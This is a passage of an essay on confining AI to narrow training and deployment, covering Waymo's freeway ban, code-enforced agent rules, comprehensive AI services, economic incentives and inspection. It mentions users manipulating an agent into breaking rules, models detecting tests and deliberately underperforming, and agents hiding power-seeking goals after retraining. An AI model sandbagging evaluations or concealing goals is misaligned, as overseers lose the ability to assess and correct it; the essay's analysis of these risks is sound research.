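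The measures can also be weaker than they look. A ten-turn limit shortens a single attempt, but an agent that can save notes could continue a longer plan in its next session.

### Where a driverless car may drive

Driverless cars are the best-documented attempt to hold an AI system to a fixed setting, because regulators make companies define that setting, called an operational design domain, in advance. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include the weather, the time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic. One company's domain might be city streets in daylight without snow.

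When a car leaves its domain, either a person must take over the driving or the car must bring itself to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". If a car meets a situation it can't manage, remote staff can advise it or give it a new goal. Emergency officials can declare an avoidance area, and the company must then direct its cars to leave or stay away.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* also requires most manufacturers to complete 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain before they can apply to deploy. According to Automotive Fleet, the DMV can later restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions if public safety requires it.

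Outside events can require a vehicle to leave its domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) considers a heavy driverless truck that police divert from a freeway. The new route may be outside the truck's domain, so the truck may have to stop instead of taking it.

Stopping can be even harder for a software agent. A shopping agent can abandon its basket, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might do as much harm by stopping as by continuing.

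### Waymo's streets and freeways

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

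Waymo's comparison covers only some of the conditions its cars might meet. The human crash rates leave out freeways, and the cities in the comparison get hardly any snow. So the 82% figure is weak evidence about how safely the cars drive on freeways.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company eventually allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. According to Sataua (2026), in the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, incidents in May 2026 led to a restriction, corrective work and a nationwide pause, and freeway rides gradually returned from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident,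 a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Under its rules, that term means a severe injury is substantially likely unless operations stop before an investigation can finish. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

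Even a restricted driving domain changes, and a self-driving car has to recognize the change before it can respond. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) points out that freeways were supposed to be the easy part. They normally have no crossings, traffic lights or pedestrians, so they look more stable than city streets, but road crews still close lanes and police officers still stop traffic.

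The cars did nothing except drive, so the limits on their actions held throughout, but their response to changed conditions failed. A company can easily keep its cars off a particular road by removing it from their maps, but a road that was open this morning may be closed tonight. A fallback can't begin until the car, or someone watching it, notices the change.

Rare conditions come up often in a large fleet. Suppose one ride in 100,000 runs into conditions outside the approved range. With half a million rides a week, this happens five times a week. If the cars detect 99% of these cases, they still miss one about every 20 weeks.

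California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The restriction is therefore temporary, but Waymo needs more capable cars to return to freeways, and it would probably have to train them on a broader range of conditions.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

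### Rules that an agent cannot break

Developers of language-model agents can enforce some limits more strictly than a car company can, because an agent acts only through software they control. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied agents with a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks require. They put rules into ordinary program code between the model and its tools. For example, when an airline agent tries to cancel a ticket, the code first checks that the ticket belongs to the customer. If it doesn't, the code blocks the cancellation, even if the customer has tricked the model into attempting it.

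A rule in the model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In one widely used test, an AI airline agent could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against this was only in the prompt.

Hong and colleagues examined the rules for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behaviour (74%), and simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93. The team then ran the agents with and without this enforcement, keeping all the rules in the prompt both times.

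| Agent and model | Rules that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, without enforcement | Task success without enforcement | Task success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement necessarily eliminated these violations, because the code blocks every action that would break one of its rules. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more tasks. The gains for the airline agents could be due to chance, but those for the car and medical agents are statistically significant.

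The medical figures warrant some caution because a language model wrote that agent's rules, and the team enforced only 23 of the 34 in the experiment. Ten of the other 11 required medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

The medical agent broke an enforceable rule in 39% of tasks when it could send general web requests to the records system. Replacing that ability with eight specific tools, without enforcing the rules, lowered the figure to 23%, but task success fell from 64% to 59%. Enforcing the rules as well raised success to 67%, which is not significantly better than the 64% achieved with general requests. Strict limits therefore seem to have done little harm to this agent's usefulness.

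Hong and colleagues suggest that enforcement helps because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem and can try a permitted alternative. This depends on flexible, goal-directed control, since an agent following a fixed routine would gain little from the message. But an agent that is good at finding other ways to reach its goal may also be good at finding gaps in the rules.

Code could not enforce the remaining quarter of the rules. Some concerned tone, the order of a conversation, or not making things up. Others required judgement, such as a rule against offering compensation unless a customer explicitly asks for it. Developers could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would frustrate customers who phrase the request differently. Otherwise, developers have to trust the model or have a second model check its work, and either model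 can make mistakes.

This method suits narrow deployment much better than general use. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found only five with checkable rules that applied across an agent's tasks, all for agents with a fixed range of tasks. When an agent can use the whole internet for any purpose, it is hard to list in advance what it should never do.

That is a good argument for restricting deployment, but it does little to support narrow training, because the code worked even though GPT-5 is a broadly trained model. For a product like an airline agent, developers can get much of the control they want without training a narrow model.

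### Why narrow settings widen

Enforced rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated, and a deployed agent's setting rarely stays the same, partly because users bring new requests. Waymo's cars drive largely where passengers want to go, and the service has expanded over time. Language models make this kind of expansion far easier. Relins and Birks note that public service staff often start using them on their own initiative, before any formal introduction. Companies also have financial reasons to let one product do more work.

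Connecting AI systems to each other also widens the range of settings they act in. An agent's tools can include other agents, and developers increasingly use standard formats that make tools easy to share. A shopping agent without email access gains it, in effect, if it can send requests to an office agent that has that access.

Rules that work for each agent separately may fail for a group of agents. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above 50 dollars. If two agents can each refund 40 dollars for the same order, a customer could receive 80 dollars without anyone approving it. To prevent this, the company needs to check the total refunded for each order, not just each agent's refund.

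Connections can also exist by mistake. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that test environments meant to be closed were connected to real systems.

People and other agents adapt to a system as well. Hong and colleagues gave the medical agent 50 extra tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate it into breaking a rule. Without enforcement, the agent broke a rule in 62% of these tasks, compared with 23% of ordinary tasks, although its tools and instructions were the same. Enforcement stopped these violations too, but real attackers can exploit whatever the rules don't cover. A developer who tests an agent only on cooperative users is testing it in a different environment from the one it will face in deployment.

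Finally, a system can change its surroundings by operating in them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found robotaxis had disrupted emergency crews and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. City agencies were still working out how to respond. Tests with a few cars could not fully show what streets would be like with a large fleet.

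Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose election forecast influences the result. They propose asking the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. That could work for a forecaster, but a self-driving taxi or a shopping agent has to affect the world to do its job.

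## What would developers give up, and would competition let them?

An airline's customer-service agent doesn't need to repair software or prove theorems, so its developer gives up little by training it narrowly. A company that sells one model for almost any job would give up much more, unless many narrow systems could together do the same jobs.

### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that many bounded systems could together do everything a general agent could, a model Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. People value an AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and no single job requires every ability an AI might have. Developers have to create each new service, but AI can increasingly do that work too. A collection of services that includes developing new ones could therefore keep expanding until it covered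 every job. Drexler concludes that a general, self-improving agent would offer "no compelling value" beyond such a collection.

Some of the controls Drexler suggests amount to narrow training. Developers could give each specialist a curriculum focused on its task, limit the information it receives, and reset it so it doesn't retain what it learns on the job. They could combine specialists for complex work and have independently built systems check each other's proposals.

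But Drexler's services model mainly restricts what each system is for, and it allows broad training at some stages. A translation system can learn from text about almost anything and still only translate. Drexler also allows agents to practise in human-like environments before they take on bounded tasks, though this brings its own risks.

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single general language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapt it to particular roles with fine-tuning and prompts. Drexler accepts that this considerably weakens one of the original arguments, that a general system would be needlessly complicated to build, but still thinks that reinforcement learning on particular tasks looks less hazardous than using it to teach general skills. That would mean broad pretraining followed by narrow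 reinforcement learning, although narrow training hasn't reliably confined pretrained models.

### Jobs that do not divide

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replied that individually powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Many tasks don't split cleanly into parts. While writing the reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it. It is hard to see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the reply. Developers could let the parts learn for themselves how to divide the work, which often performs better than a division designed by people. But then people might not know what each part was doing, and the services model depends on every service having a known task.

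Different jobs also use many of the same abilities. Suppose language and common sense take 100 units of training, and the special skills for each job take one more. Fifty separate specialists would need 5,050 units, while one general system would need 150. Drexler's services could avoid most of this duplication by sharing well-tested components, such as one for understanding language. But that shared component would then contain most of the abilities that let the general system do many different jobs.

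An unfamiliar job also requires deciding which services to combine. Ngo expects that a coordinator making this decision would need a broad understanding of the world and long training episodes. If it pursued goals, it could use all the other services to reach them. Developers might divide the coordinator into bounded services too, but Ngo doubts the result would be competitive.

Generalization is most valuable where training data is scarce. Nobody can give an AI a million attempts at running a company for ten years. Ngo points out that people didn't evolve to run companies, but some can learn to in a few years because they evolved general skills, such as abstraction and understanding other minds. An AI that can transfer its skills could learn the job in a similar way, while a specialized AI would have little data to learn from.

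Even so, Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. Many jobs have plenty of training data. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do.

### Why agents tend to replace tools

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about a different restriction, limiting AI to "tools" that only give information or advice and leave a person to decide whether to act on it. Gwern argues that competition will push people to let AI act for itself.

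The argument starts with the claim that the faster an AI works, the more a job speeds up when no person has to check the results. Suppose a job takes an hour, with the AI working for 30 minutes and a person checking its work for another 30. An AI ten times faster would reduce the total only to 33 minutes. The check would then take up 91% of the time, and removing it would make the job eleven times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only some of its steps get faster.

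A person working with an AI may eventually do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Customers also tend to want results instead of advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination and would often be happy to let someone else drive.

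Gwern also claims, less obviously, that acting makes an AI better at learning and reasoning. An AI that can choose its own data, experiments and tools can concentrate on what it doesn't yet know. For example, an experiment that stops as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the data a fixed plan would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always match an AI that only advises by giving advice and taking no other action, so with enough training it should do at least as well.

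Most of this argument concerns whether a person or the AI takes the actions, which is separate from how varied the AI's training was. A trading program that knows only one market can still get the full speed benefit of buying and selling without human approval. Companies could therefore replace tools with agents and still train them narrowly. The point about learning is a stronger reason for breadth, because an agent that chooses its own data and tools can broaden its own experience.

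A broadly trained agent may not always be able to do what a narrow one does, because training in many environments at once can make a model worse at each of them. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### A growth model with two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, estimates how large the economic incentive could be. It compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI can replace both workers and researchers, and developers can create more AI workers as computing gets cheaper. Output in Agent World is

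Y = K^α [A(L + ωN)]^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI workers. Each AI worker does the work of ω people, and α is 0.35. If AI workers are as numerous and as productive as people, labour doubles and output rises by 57%, even with no change in capital or technology. AI researchers also make technology improve faster. In Tool World, N is always zero.

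Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain assumptions.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its economy is about 3.6 times as large. That ratio is higher than the growth rates in the table would suggest because Agent World grows explosively in a few simulations. Growing at 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years makes an economy about 2.1 times as large, and growing at 4.6% makes it about 1.7 times as large.

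Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment and that the change to an economy of AI workers goes smoothly. Sytsma also says it is unsurprising that Agent World grows faster, because the model defines Tool World as limited by human population growth. The result therefore measures an incentive to build autonomous AI, assuming it is safe.

The model doesn't measure how much would be lost by training agents narrowly. Waymo's cars do only one job, but they would count as AI workers in the model because they do it without a driver. An economy with many narrowly trained agents would fall somewhere between the two worlds, depending on how many jobs the agents could do, especially in research. In the simulations, the growth advantage is small when AI agents make up less than a quarter of researchers and very large when they make up at least 90%. If narrow agents could do only half of all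 research jobs, the economy might miss most of the potential gain.

Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current economic output, depending on how much one dislikes risk, to make up for its slower growth through 2045. A society that considers a catastrophe as bad as losing 100 years of output should therefore prefer tools if they reduce the probability of that catastrophe by more than about 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

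A company earns money from faster growth but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a stronger reason to build agents than society does. It also has a reason to hurry, because in the model, having AI agents that can start to multiply themselves a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output.

### What laboratories are buying

AI companies are spending heavily to give their models more varied practice. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, credit the major gains of late 2025 to more computing for reinforcement learning. This training requires environments and tasks for models to practice on. DeepSeek creates thousands of synthetic environments, and a growing number of startups sell environments.

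Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing, a venture capital firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year, but expects this to grow three to five times into 2026. Both figures are uncertain, and Wing has an interest in the market's growth. It invested in the environment company Bespoke Labs in July 2026, as did insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

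Other startups are selling simulated workplaces. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, which makes copies of popular applications, was valued at $750 million. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, Plato raised $16 million in October 2026 to build simulated jobs for agents, and its investors include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

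The interviews by Barber and Denain, and industry estimates they cite, give an idea of prices in early 2026.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing to train a model on one task | about $2,400 |

At these prices, narrow specialists might not be worth building for many smaller jobs. A specialist that needs one high-quality environment and 500 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $800,000, plus $1.2 million for computing. A company that would save $100,000 a year by automating the job wouldn't pay for that. But if a model that has practised on similar software can already do the job, automating it costs much less.

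Developers who trained narrowly would give up this kind of transfer, which buyers seem to value. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but transfer less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Interviewees expected growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and in longer tasks that involve several programs. A researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

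Giving up varied environments would also save developers relatively little. Even spending $1 billion on environments would equal about 5% of the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend in 2026 on computing for research and development. Poor environments can waste much of that computing, so developers have good reason to buy better ones even at high prices.

### Would better environments speed up progress?

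Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that better environments are unlikely to cause a sudden jump in ability. Developers were already improving their environments in 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend in AI progress includes those gains. Further improvements would help continue the trend but probably wouldn't push progress above it.

Even so, a developer that gave up varied environments might not keep pace. Redwood Research expects better environments to drive a substantial part of progress, and argues that progress would slow without a steady supply of such advances. A company that stopped improving its environments would therefore probably fall behind.

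The loss might be smaller than it seems, however. Redwood Research also expects that spending on environments takes money from other projects that are nearly as useful. A developer that restricted its environments could return the money to those projects and recover some of the lost progress, though nobody has measured how much.

By the essay's calculation, a company with $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. In 2025, Redwood Research thought that AI would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by itself. Software agents have since built collections like *Agent-World*, so developers may no longer have to pay human engineers for each environment.

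### What could hold restraint in place?

Customers may prefer narrow agents for some jobs. Doubts about reliability and security are already holding back the use of agents, and a bank may prefer one that does a single job predictably. But developers can usually meet this demand by restricting a general model, as with the airline agents.

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, contributed to research priorities agreed after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. One priority is to avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. For example, a driverless car that outperformed every human driver would still pose little risk of escaping human control, because it could only drive.

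The contributors suggest limiting generality by suppressing a model's abilities in high-risk subjects, and they also support filtering its pretraining data. Neither method restricts the number of environments. The contributors warn that ways of avoiding hazardous abilities are not always reliable or competitive, so a company that was the only one using them could lose customers to its competitors.

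Laws could make every company follow the same rules. The EU's AI Act already defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of these models have extra duties, such as documenting how the models work and summarizing their training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough threshold, which a model meets if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training used more operations than that.

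The Act therefore gives a small advantage to narrow models, which avoid these duties. But it allows general models, and for most large developers the duties are probably a far smaller burden than giving up generality would be. The test also depends on what a model can do, not on how many environments it trained in.

Liability could create a stronger incentive by making companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose broad training would earn a company an extra $50 million but add a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would do better to train narrowly. But a company worth $2 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 million and it would still expect to profit from taking the risk. Liability therefore works poorly for the largest disasters unless companies have to insure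 against them. Liability also gives companies a reason to try restrictions on deployment first, because those are usually cheaper.

Website owners can also impose limits. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. These measures can keep agents away from the real store, but developers can still train them on a copy.

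International agreements could address competition between countries. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking discusses whether chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could provide more time. Such an agreement would have to overcome the incentive Sytsma describes, because a country that used autonomous AI could grow much faster than one that didn't. It would also have to deal with models whose weights anyone can download, because even if the developer trained such a model in only a few environments, someone else could train it in more later.

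### What could an inspector measure?

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if they can detect violations. Even a simple count of training environments would be hard to verify.

| What an inspector could check | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|
| Total computing used in training | Whether the model trained in one environment or thousands |
| Purchases of environments | Environments that the developer built itself |
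| Environments on the developer's computers | Whether the developer used them for training or only for testing |
| Records of training runs | Runs that the developer left out |
| The finished model's performance in secret environments | Abilities that the model hides or can't express through the interface |

Inspecting suppliers would not solve this. Barber and Denain found that environment companies often don't know exactly how laboratories use their products. A laboratory can use the same environment for reinforcement learning, for testing, or to produce examples for another model to imitate. Laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

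A large violation might use only a small share of a developer's computing. Suppose a developer secretly trained a model on 100 tasks in each of 1,000 environments. At $2,400 per task, this would cost $240 million, or a little over 1% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. An inspector who saw only the total would probably not notice it.

Detailed training records would be more useful, especially if the chips or data centre recorded each run in a form the developer couldn't alter. The records would have to include the environments themselves, so that inspectors could see how much they differed. Developers would resist sharing their environments because these reveal what they are trying to teach their models.

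An inspector could also test the finished model in new environments kept secret from the developer. But some models can detect tests and may deliberately do badly on them. Letting the model practice briefly with each new interface would teach it unfamiliar commands, and might also reveal some abilities it had hidden.

A model might score well in unfamiliar environments because of its pretraining rather than varied training environments, though the cause may not matter for safety. A rule that limited such performance would cover both cases, but it would also restrict many of the general models that companies now sell.

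### Starting broad and ending narrow

Ngo has proposed a compromise between narrow and unrestricted training. It starts by ordering four kinds of training from the safest to the riskiest.

| Kind of training | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | A system with no experience of acting, which may have no goals |
| Reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games | An agent with bounded goals that may be good only at those tasks |
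| Reinforcement learning on general tasks in large, long-running simulations | An agent with general skills that may develop large-scale goals |
| Competition among many agents | Fast improvement, but perhaps also deception and aggression |

Ngo thought the safer kinds would also make it harder to produce general intelligence. Ngo therefore proposed starting with the riskiest kind and moving to safer ones as the system became more capable. Most of the difficulty might be in getting started. Ngo's example was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before the age of two but later earned a university degree in four years. Ngo suggested she could learn from so little information because evolution had already prepared her brain.

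The plan works only if the system loses dangerous habits from its early training, and Ngo was very unsure whether it would. Brown and Young's maze agents still valued features of their first goal after retraining, which is a bad sign. Ngo had a similar worry that an agent that learns early to gather resources might later seem to be a good chief executive while waiting until it had more power. Ngo suggested removing the parts of the network responsible for goals before moving to safer training, but researchers would first have to find them.

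The safest stage might also be less safe than it looks. One reader pointed out that a system able to reliably answer "how do I get from here to the bank?" needs a map and some way of finding a route, so it could contain a planner even if it never took an action.

This proposal might be easier for competitive developers to accept because it lets them use broad training to reach a high level of ability. The system would probably learn agentic generalization during that first stage, so the proposal can't prevent it and instead aims to reduce the pressure toward large-scale goals later on.

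Developers have mostly moved in the opposite direction, from text to limited tasks such as mathematics and coding, and now to simulated offices and longer jobs. Pretraining on text has also weakened Ngo's reason for starting with the riskiest kind of training, because it gives models broad knowledge before they take any actions. A developer could stop at limited tasks, but the growing market for simulated workplaces suggests that most don't intend to.
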